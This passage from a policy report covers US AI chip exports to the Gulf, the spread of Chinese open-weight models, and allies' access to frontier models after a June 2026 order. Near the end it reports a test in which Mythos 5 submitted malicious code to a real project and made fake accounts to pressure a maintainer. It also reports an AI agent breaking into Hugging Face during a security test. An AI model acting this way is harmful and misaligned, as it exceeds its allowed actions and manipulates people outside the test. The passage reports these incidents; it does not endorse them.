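Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had criticised the design in June, arguing that the government was leaving the main strategic decisions to whichever consortia applied, while telling companies little about which markets mattered or what buyers there wanted. They also pointed out that public support makes the most difference to deals that would not happen without it, but that these often lack a sound business case. The call does favour markets where a buyer is choosing between American and Chinese technology, but the department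 uses no fixed scoring and said it would approve every proposal it found to be in the national interest.

### How the United Arab Emirates got its chips

The largest known deals have come through Washington's negotiations with individual Gulf governments. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest in working with the United States. In December 2023 the chief executive of its leading AI company, G42, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recounts that Microsoft and G42 formed a partnership in 2024 with the Biden administration's support.

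G42 did not quickly receive many chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that older rules still required American approval for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE after Trump dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, enough to fill one 100-megawatt data centre in each country.

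The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and its licences limited the chips' remote use from China. It reportedly also pressed the UAE to keep its promises to invest in the United States before it would authorise the sale. American officials worried about G42's reported ties to Huawei and the UAE's wider relationship with China. By July 2026 only a first batch of the chips had reached G42.

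On 10 July the department removed most of these obstacles by moving the UAE into the export category of close American allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and American companies operating there, including Amazon and xAI, no longer needed licences for AI chips. *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (Semafor, 2026) reports that no other state in the Middle East, not even Israel, had this status.

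The department mostly gave reasons other than AI, citing the UAE's trade with the United States, its investments there, and its help against Iran, including in the war that began in February 2026. Just Security adds that the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing raises a question about motive, but it does not show that the stake influenced the decision.

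Washington seems to have got little in return on China. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners, but they made no visible concession on the UAE's relations with China. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* notes that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both operate in the UAE. G42's decision to give up Chinese hardware therefore applied only to G42, and an Emirati bank, for example, could still rent computing power from Alibaba.

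Just Security warned in August that, without licences, the United States had also lost its limits on remote use of Emirati data centres from China. The November data-centre rule partly addresses this by covering large rentals.

Qatar got more chips than G42 had been allowed in 2025, but on tighter terms than the UAE now has. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) gives Qatar's terms.

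| | UAE, November 2025 | UAE, since July 2026 | Qatar, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Up to 35,000 for G42 | No fixed number | Up to 300,000 through 2028 |
| Recipients | G42 | Government, G42, other approved companies and American companies | 100,000 for the national AI company, QAI; 200,000 for American companies' data centres |
| Security terms | Security and reporting conditions in the licence | Earlier licence conditions no longer apply | Controls on physical and remote access; checks on customers; monitoring by BIS |

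The department mentioned no limit on Chinese suppliers when it announced the Qatari deal, but it reserved two-thirds of the chips for data centres that American companies operate. This may protect American interests better than a ban on Huawei equipment would, since the operator decides who uses the machines and has to obey American law. It also means that American companies will control most of the new computing power in Qatar.

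The Gulf states may also struggle to use what they are allowed to buy. Iran has attacked data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and as of August, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. According to an estimate published by Just Security, a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance would together make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States.

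### Pax Silica and the supply of materials

The United States also needs supplies from other countries to build the AI systems it wants to sell to them. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition covering the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. In the declaration, which is not binding, the signatories say they will work together on investment and supply projects, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive technology.

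Membership could be most useful for materials such as rare earths, most of which China refines. A magnet maker in Japan and a refinery in Australia are more likely to expand if each expects the other to still be operating in ten years. In August 2026 the State Department added a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

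But membership does not guarantee American chips. Israel signed before the UAE but still lacks the UAE's export status. Singapore also signed at the start, and in November 2026 BIS put it among the five countries for which most buyers of advanced chips need a licence. Singapore's experience indicates that Washington decides on chip access separately from membership.

### Whether control and promotion are compatible

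The administration sees no conflict between selling AI and restricting it. In announcing the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. On this view, the controls target China and buyers who would pass chips on to it, while honest customers get better access than they had under Biden. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, makes this argument most fully in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. It holds that "rigorous and consistent security rules" can stop the diversion of chips, and that American standards will spread along with American products.

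The Gulf deals give this argument some support. Fear that chips would reach China delayed sales to the UAE for more than a year, so a buyer that accepts inspections and checks on its customers may get chips sooner. Qatar agreed to such terms five months after the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. Qatar's interest in 300,000 American chips suggests the cutoff had not destroyed confidence in American suppliers generally. Its decision is weaker evidence of whether governments still trust American closed models, because no other country could have supplied as many chips of that quality, and installed chips keep working if relations worsen.

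Some critics think the administration is giving away too much. Just Security argues that control over computing power may be one of America's most valuable assets in the coming years, and that Trump handed much of it to the UAE for very little. American officials now see less of what happens in Emirati data centres and have less legal power to intervene. The criticism is persuasive because the department could have authorised more chips under the 2025 conditions, much as it later did for Qatar.

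Winter-Levy and Tawil worry about the buyers, because the countries where American support might decide a sale could also buy from China and usually want to keep both options. Yet they also advise the government to favour "sticky" deals, which create lock-in. This is sensible advice for a seller, but cautious buyers want to avoid such deals. Their article appeared on 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department gave buyers a much stronger reason for caution.

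If the Indonesian hospitals' package had relied on Fable 5, they would have lost the model that Friday. They would have kept the servers, the labelled records and the application, but the application could no longer have written discharge letters. If the consortium had prepared for this, the hospitals might have connected the application to another model within days. An American open-weight model on servers in Jakarta would have kept working without interruption. The call for proposals allows either design and does not require a consortium to have a substitute ready.

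The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* recommends that packages address concerns about sovereignty with data centres in the buyer's country and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. It also suggests giving buyers the means to test models themselves. These measures would reassure a ministry that fears American spying, but would do much less for one that fears losing access to a closed model, because the provider can shut it off wherever the data centre is.

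The administration's case also depends on consistency. In 2026 the US dropped almost all of its strict licensing requirements for the UAE but tightened those for Singapore and Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that countries which tolerate evasion of the November rule may face import restrictions or a lower export status. Each decision may be justified, but a government planning a data centre that will take two years to build cannot tell which rules will apply when it opens. Just Security points out that even the UAE may lose its privileges under another president.

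MGX, an AI investor in Abu Dhabi, has put more money into a data centre near Paris built around the French developer Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. Just Security interprets both investments as attempts to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. However, both investors may simply expect a profit, and neither deal replaces American chips.

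A seller could reduce the risk by promising several months' notice before any withdrawal, or by promising to pay for the customer's move to another model. The promise to pay is worth more, because an American company must stop serving a customer if the Commerce Department orders it to, whatever the contract says, but it can still owe that customer money.

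## The spread of Chinese open-weight models abroad

A foreign customer who fears being cut off from American models can download an open-weight model and run it without any supplier's permission. The most popular open-weight models are Chinese. American restrictions may have helped them spread, but the models are also cheap and capable, and foreigners were adopting them quickly well before the order of June 2026.

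### Downloads, derived models and national projects

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in late July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

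Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a company whose software fetches a small model for each test can add hundreds of downloads, while a bank that copies a large model once and serves a million customers adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all downloads. China's lead comes largely from small Qwen models. In February 2026, six of them had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia, combined. When Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size, two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had exceptionally high downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than expected.

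Retraining or adapting an existing model to make a new one, called a derived model, takes more commitment than downloading it. Chinese models were the starting point for 10 per cent of new derived models in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026. Over the same period, the share based on European models fell from a peak of 58 per cent to 4 per cent.

Some governments have also built on Chinese weights. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) mentions Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think, both based on Qwen. Singapore's programme had adapted models from Meta and Google before releasing its first Qwen version in November 2025, seven months before the June order. Both countries also joined Pax Silica and buy American chips, so choosing a Chinese model has not cut them off from American technology.

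### Why the OpenRouter figures differ

Most news reports on the popularity of Chinese models rely on OpenRouter, an American company that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different suppliers and measures use in tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter's weekly tokens rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported that the Chinese share was 61 per cent by 25 February 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser gave the same figure in July, but only for usage "among the top models".

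Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models accounted for 19 trillion. The six Chinese models therefore had 85 per cent of the top nine's tokens and 53 per cent of all tokens on the platform. Including Chinese models outside the top nine would raise the second figure.

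Other figures cover only American customers. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for more than 60 per cent of all OpenRouter traffic and, in mid-July, a record 58 per cent of American firms' tokens. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of about 60 per cent for US companies and a GuruFocus estimate of 63 per cent for the first week of July. CNBC's figures, published on 7 July, showed a weekly peak of only 46 per cent, according to Park at the news site Forkast.

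CNBC's data may have ended some weeks before the others', and the analysts may have defined a US company differently. Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) assigned customers to countries by billing address, so a Berlin team that paid with its San Francisco parent's card would have counted as American. All the estimates show rapid growth from the 4.5 per cent that CNBC reported for the first half of 2025.

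Token counts also overstate how many people have switched, because agents resend their earlier instructions and files to the model at every step. In October the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a human user, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents accounted for 79 per cent of tokens in November but only 21 per cent of requests. One DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week Yicai reported on, so a fairly small number of heavy users could shift the national shares.

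Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31 per cent to 78 per cent in the year to late November 2026, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that seven Chinese companies among the ten largest open-weight developers had 83 per cent of the open-weight tokens. Yet closed models took nearly three-quarters of customers' spending. Customers paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models, presumably because they thought the answers were worth the higher price.

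OpenRouter is only a small part of the market. Its data exclude requests that customers send directly to OpenAI or through a big cloud company, which leaves out much of the use of American closed models. They also exclude use on private servers, such as a ministry running Qwen on its own machines. Fortune (2026) reports a much smaller shift among customers of Ramp, an American business payments company. Of those that spent money on AI, 6.1 per cent paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Ramp counts paying businesses, however small their use, so its figures probably give a better idea than OpenRouter's of how many ordinary American companies have tried such platforms.

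### Price, quality and openness

Price explains much of the growth. Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Park, and some gaps are wider. A million tokens of input cost $5.00 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $0.14 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash. An agent that needs 100 requests of average length to finish a job would process 8.6 million tokens, nearly all of them input. That would cost about $43 with GPT-5.5 and $1.20 with DeepSeek, before any discount for repeated text. A company that runs thousands of such jobs would notice the difference far more than a person who asks a chatbot ten questions a day.

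Chinese models had to be good as well as cheap to spread abroad. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024 and stayed ahead. Their lead in adoption was larger than their lead in quality, which Lambert and Brand attribute to users of open models tending to pick the best one available. According to OpenRouter, only a few developers had models that could run agents well in January and February 2026, but open-weight models became good enough as the year went on.

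Openness helps these models spread in several ways. Any company can host a published model, so hosts compete on price. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* describes American start-ups that use Chinese models through hosting companies, partly to keep their customers' data in the United States. In poorer countries, small models may be the only ones an organisation can run itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with AI chips, and argues that restricting open models would make the other countries more dependent on foreign providers.

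Organisations can also use self-hosted models for work that hosted commercial models refuse. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company, during an OpenAI security test. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models over the internet, but these refused to handle the malicious code. The staff finished the work on their own machines with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Their reasons for using it were unrelated to export controls.

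American companies' behaviour is some of the best evidence that restrictions were not the main cause of the shift to Chinese models. Export controls on models threaten foreigners far more than Americans, yet American firms were sending at least 30 per cent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February, four months before the order. Cheng (2026) also concludes in *China's cheap AI flood* that price is driving the shift. But Cheng quotes Airbnb, which newspapers had named as an adopter, as saying that its AI runs mainly on American models and its use of Chinese ones is "limited".

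### Whether chip controls pushed China towards open models

Restrictions could still have contributed at an earlier stage, by giving Chinese developers a reason to publish their weights. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. They counted "forks", the copies that programmers make of a project in order to work on it themselves, in the five weeks before and after four American policy events:

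- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking;
- the chip export controls of 7 October 2022;
- the tighter controls of 17 October 2023;
- the further revision of 2 December 2024.

The study compared forks of language-model projects with forks of other projects, in both China and the United States. A general rise in interest in language models should have increased forks of those projects in both countries, and a general rise in Chinese programmers' activity should have increased their forks of other projects too. Subtracting both effects leaves the change specific to Chinese interest in language models.

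After the events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by an average of 0.143 in the Chinese group, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the American group, or about one every 83 weeks. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted more than American researchers towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models. Jin and colleagues describe both results as associations and do not say that the controls caused them.

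Jin and colleagues are right to be cautious. GitHub's public data do not reliably show where a programmer lives, so they used the time of day. They assigned a fork to China if it happened in hour 17 or earlier, and to the United States if it happened later. If the times were in Greenwich time, as GitHub's records normally are, the Chinese group covers 18 hours of every day, including the whole European working day and most of the American morning. Some of the response attributed to China may therefore have come from programmers elsewhere, such as in India or Germany.

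Other events overlap with the policy changes. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four policy changes, giving programmers good reason to copy language-model projects that month regardless of US policy. The baseline for the October 2022 controls is the week before them, which fell mostly in China's National Day holiday. Comparing language-model projects with others should remove most of any holiday effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 come from language-model projects alone. The weeks after the first policy change also overlap with the weeks before the second.

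The study therefore makes it plausible that chip controls encouraged Chinese interest in open models, but it does not show by how much. China's government was already promoting open source in its 2021 five-year plan, before the controls. All four events also concerned chips, so the study cannot measure the effect of cutting foreigners off from a model.

Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American programmers copied new open models at similar rates just after release, though growth levelled off sooner in the United States. Researchers at American companies mention Qwen and DeepSeek in their papers, but the models almost never appear in American patents. Jin and colleagues attribute this to legal caution and think patents understate commercial use. Companies may also prefer American models for the products they patent.

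### What happened after the June order

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three announcements as responses to the order of 12 June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Sources disagree about the date of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai released it in stages. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* dates the release to 13 June. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* reports that the weights came on 16 June, three days after the first rollout. GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026) is dated 19 June and says that Z.ai was opening the model to subscribers of its programming service and would publish the weights the following week. This reads like a late reprint of the announcement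 of Saturday, 13 June. If so, subscribers could use GLM-5.2 the day after the order, but nobody could download it until Tuesday, 16 June.

Z.ai clearly used the order in its marketing. Its announcement referred to moments when "some cutting-edge models suddenly become unavailable", and the company opened access at 17:21, the same time of day that Lutnick's letter had reached Anthropic. But Z.ai cannot have trained the model overnight, so the order at most affected when and how it launched a nearly finished product.

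The same is probably true of Rio de Janeiro, whose model Graylin and Rosenwasser date to 14 June. A city government could hardly have planned, trained and approved a model in two days. They do not date Sakana's release, which came before their article of 1 July. Its slogan shows that Sakana expected customers to worry about export controls, and that countries other than China also hoped to gain from that worry. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

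GLM-5.2 was a good substitute for Fable 5, though a weaker model. On AA-Briefcase, a test of business documents such as spreadsheets and memos, it scored 1,266 points, against 1,356 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,587 for Fable 5. Under the usual formula for such ratings, judges would prefer Fable 5's work to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time, and Opus 4.8's to GLM-5.2's about 63% of the time. The order did not affect Opus 4.8, so a customer who lost Fable 5 and wanted only the best remaining model did not need to leave Anthropic. The reasons to try GLM-5.2 were its price and protection against another order.

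Chinese models gained users that summer. In July they held all five top places on OpenRouter for the first time. Fortune (2026) cites estimates that people downloaded the Kimi app more than 930,000 times in the week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, three times as many as the week before. In the United States, downloads rose almost fivefold, to about 86,000. But a popular new model would have attracted users even without the order, and Chinese models had already led OpenRouter's rankings every week since about the beginning of May. Isolating the order's effect would require comparing customers who had used Fable 5 with similar customers who had not.

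### How close the substitutes are

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 over the internet from 16 July but published the weights only on 27 July. The model accepts images and text and can take in a million tokens at a time, but Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. At the old Chinese price of about 300,000 dollars for a server with eight H200s, 64 chips would cost 2.4 million dollars before electricity and staff. Most organisations will therefore use Kimi K3 through a hosting company. They can change hosts if one withdraws the model, which Anthropic's customers could not do in June.

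Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with the subject:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute, 2025 | Hacking tests, January to September | 6 to 10 months |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

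Commey reports the British figures, which are partly based on unpublished results. The research group Epoch AI gave its estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka calculated his in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from scores collected by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The gap may not have halved between October and December, because the average gap across many subjects can be smaller than the gap in hacking. If the accusations of distillation are right, the size of the gap may also depend on continued access to American models' answers.

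Raschka estimated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models. A buyer that wants to keep the weights but avoid Chinese models must therefore accept a model about three months behind the Chinese ones. The gap makes no difference for sorting invoices, but it matters to a company that looks for flaws in its own software, because attackers may be using newer models.

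### When the better model is worth the risk

A buyer can weigh the advantage of a better model against the expected cost of a cut-off. Let V be how much more the American closed model is worth to the buyer each year than the best Chinese open-weight one, after accounting for the difference in price. Let p be the chance of a cut-off in any year and C what it would cost the buyer. The American model is worth the risk only if V is greater than p × C.

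As the quality gap between American and Chinese models narrows, customers become more sensitive to political risk, even if the risk stays the same. In an illustrative example, an American model is worth 60,000 dollars a year more than a Chinese one to a logistics company in Nairobi, and a sudden cut-off would cost the company 800,000 dollars in missed deliveries and emergency programming. The company should keep the American model as long as the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 7.5 per cent. If better Chinese models reduced the advantage to 30,000 dollars, that threshold would fall to 3.75 per cent.

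The company's third choice is to keep a Chinese model tested and ready as a fallback. Suppose this costs 15,000 dollars a year and cuts the cost of losing the American model to 150,000 dollars. The table gives the expected yearly gain from each choice, compared with using only the Chinese model.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | American model alone | American model with Chinese fallback |
|---|---|---|
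| 1 per cent | $52,000 | $43,500 |
| 5 per cent | $20,000 | $37,500 |
| 10 per cent | −$20,000 | $30,000 |
| 35 per cent | −$220,000 | −$7,500 |

With these numbers, the fallback is worth its cost once the risk exceeds 2.3 per cent, but the company should give up the American model only if the risk exceeds 30 per cent. A frightening but rare event like the June order would then lead many customers to add a Chinese model while keeping the American one. Downloads of Chinese models would rise, but Anthropic's sales might hardly fall. This fits the pattern on OpenRouter, where cheap open models handle most of the usage and closed ones earn most of the money, although price alone could explain it.

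The hardest number to estimate is p, the probability that Washington will withdraw a model. It has withdrawn a widely used model only once, for 18 days, which is little basis for predicting how often it will do so or for how long. A hospital may also refuse to treat a small chance of disaster as a modest average loss. Downloaded weights carry a milder risk, since Beijing could stop later releases.

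### Whom withholding a model delays

Governments must also decide whether a dangerous model should be available at all. Withholding it is supposed to delay attackers, but it also delays the people who defend computer systems. Commey built a mathematical model to work out when the delay does more good than harm.

Commey distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence service, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a model or using a foreign one. Defenders can look for one too, usually with less money. Opportunists, such as petty criminals, use whatever is easy to get. Each of the first two groups finds a substitute at a constant rate, which he writes as λ. The chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years.

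In his illustrative baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate (λ) of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. After one year under restriction, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would give everyone the model, raising access by 39 percentage points among adversaries and 50 among defenders. Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders.

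That does not settle whether to release the model. Opportunists have almost no substitutes for it, so release gives them nearly all of its power, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries do, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders.

To compare policies, he adds up each year's benefits minus harms, counts later years for less, and subtracts a one-off cost for what cannot be undone. The results for the baseline, in arbitrary units where higher is better, are:

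| Policy | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public weights with safeguards | −1.067 |
| Public weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 |
| Permanent controlled access | −1.459 |
| Public weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 |

Commey's best head start for defenders was 1.72 years, close to the two-year limit he had set, so he warns against treating it as a recommendation. A head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. At his baseline rates, defenders have about a 72 per cent chance of doing so with a window of 1.72 years, but only 18 per cent with a window of one month. Washington's trusted partner programme gives defenders a model first, so by this reasoning it should be judged by how quickly partners repair their systems.

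Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Public weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them and permanent control in 18 per cent. These percentages depend on the input ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control came out best in 8 per cent of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32 per cent when he widened them.

The model assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless, which is doubtful here because GLM-5.2 could replace Fable 5 for some tasks and not others. Its assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently is also doubtful, since both groups get new weights on the day Moonshot publishes them. Commey did not estimate the rates from data, and he lists the time each group needs to find a substitute among the quantities that nobody has measured.

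His analysis is most useful when a state already has an equivalent model. Withholding another one then does not limit that state and deprives defenders of a tool, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm. China is close to this position for the abilities Amazon demonstrated in June, since Kimi K2.7 could reproduce them. The baseline also does not separately count the harm of a provider suddenly withdrawing a model. Including it would weaken the case for controlled access, particularly for foreign defenders whose security work depends on a model they could lose overnight.

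## Allied governments' access to US frontier models

Allied governments want American frontier models for three purposes. Agencies such as tax offices may use them for routine work like drafting letters. Safety institutes test new models, preferably before release, to learn what they can do and whether their safeguards hold. The people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids use the strongest models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

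Each purpose requires a different model or kind of access. The tax office can use Fable 5 with all its filters, while defenders want something like Mythos 5, which has fewer. Testers need the model early, and often without its safeguards, because they cannot measure a dangerous ability that a filter blocks. Washington can therefore allow a country one kind of access and refuse it another. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a lack of common rules on access, with AI companies setting the terms case by case. Even the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside testers without defining it.

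### What allies lost in June

The order of 12 June 2026 affected all three kinds of access. Government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, had no contractual remedy. Defenders lost Mythos 5 just as Anthropic was opening Project Glasswing to more of them. The project had begun in April with about 50 partners. *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that in early June Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including health care providers and operators of power, water and communications networks.

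Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that defenders who tested Mythos early, such as the American companies Cisco and Dragos, could still use the older preview version. The order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Reuters wrote in the same week that the EU was still seeking access to Mythos, so ENISA may have lost a tool it had been promised rather than one it already relied on.

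According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. His warning applies most directly to everyday government use. A tax office that has rebuilt its work around a closed model has to stop that work when it loses access, whereas losing a model for 18 days mostly delays a safety institute.

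### The G7 and NATO summits

Macron was hosting the G7 summit in Evian three days after the order. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations raised wider access to US models with the Americans, mainly Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story based on three diplomatic sources, describes a plan to admit selected "trusted partners". One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

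Whether the trusted partners are countries or companies affects who decides which organizations get the model. If Germany were the partner, Berlin could presumably decide which German hospitals got it. If the partners were individual German companies, Washington would keep that decision and could drop one company without a dispute with Germany. The White House said only that it had "an open line of communication" with allies and was still dealing with its security concerns about Anthropic's model.

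The heads of the AI companies also met the leaders at Evian. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The most concrete news concerned only Washington and Anthropic, which were working on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is. When Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June, only American organisations regained access.

By the time NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Fable 5 was available everywhere again and the dispute was about Mythos. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes allies frustrated by Washington's swings between restricting the model and widening access to it. American agencies were testing Mythos for both cyber defence and digital espionage. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could have every capability their adversaries had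 if they moved first, but their access to Mythos depended on Washington's approval.

Stanciuc expected the subject to get little official mention at the summit, and neither NATO nor Washington appears to have announced an access agreement afterwards. Allies later got access through separate talks with Washington and the companies.

### Britain's dispute over testing

Britain had more to offer in such talks than most allies. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and American companies had let it test their models before release. They did so voluntarily, so Britain had no legal right to access future models. AISI had examined the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, and it appears to have regained access to Mythos 5 by July.

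On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, leaving AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The Financial Times, cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that similar American organisations had received the model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision worried Whitehall officials and prompted talk of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

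On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Withholding them had at first looked like Anthropic's own choice. The office was one of two White House offices that had asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6. Stan (2026) recounts in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September.

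A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the US government came first "because they're American companies", and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The June executive order gives the US government access first. But AISI took part in testing before the June launch, so Washington has since either adopted a stricter policy or begun to enforce an old one.

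AISI's testing can be much less useful if it happens after the US government's. Suppose a company finishes a model 35 days before its planned launch. If the US government takes the full 30 days that the June order allows, AISI has five days left. It may find a serious fault, but the company will have little chance to fix it without delaying the launch. If the company launches as soon as the US government finishes, AISI can only test a model that customers are already using.

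The British government said little in public at first. In January, AI minister Kanishka Narayan had refused to give Parliament a "running commentary" on which models AISI was testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's new model. Narayan meanwhile lobbied for a change, the Telegraph reported.

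Washington withdrew its request within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays the Telegraph's report of 11 October that companies could again give Britain early access without angering the Trump administration. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing models before release. He was "very confident" of that, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Neither government seems to have published any terms, and Washington can make the same request about the next model.

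Neither side's public account mentions China, but the two countries' testers were working together on Chinese models. In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. That cooperation gave Washington a practical reason to restore access, since continuing to withhold it would weaken a partner that helps the US measure its main rival's progress.

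An accident at AISI could also have made Washington more cautious. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, during a test, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. AISI identified the incident in July, two months before the White House request became public, but no official has connected the two. American laboratories have had similar accidents, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, also in July, so the incident supports secure testing everywhere more than it supports keeping models from Britain.

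### Who had access by late 2026

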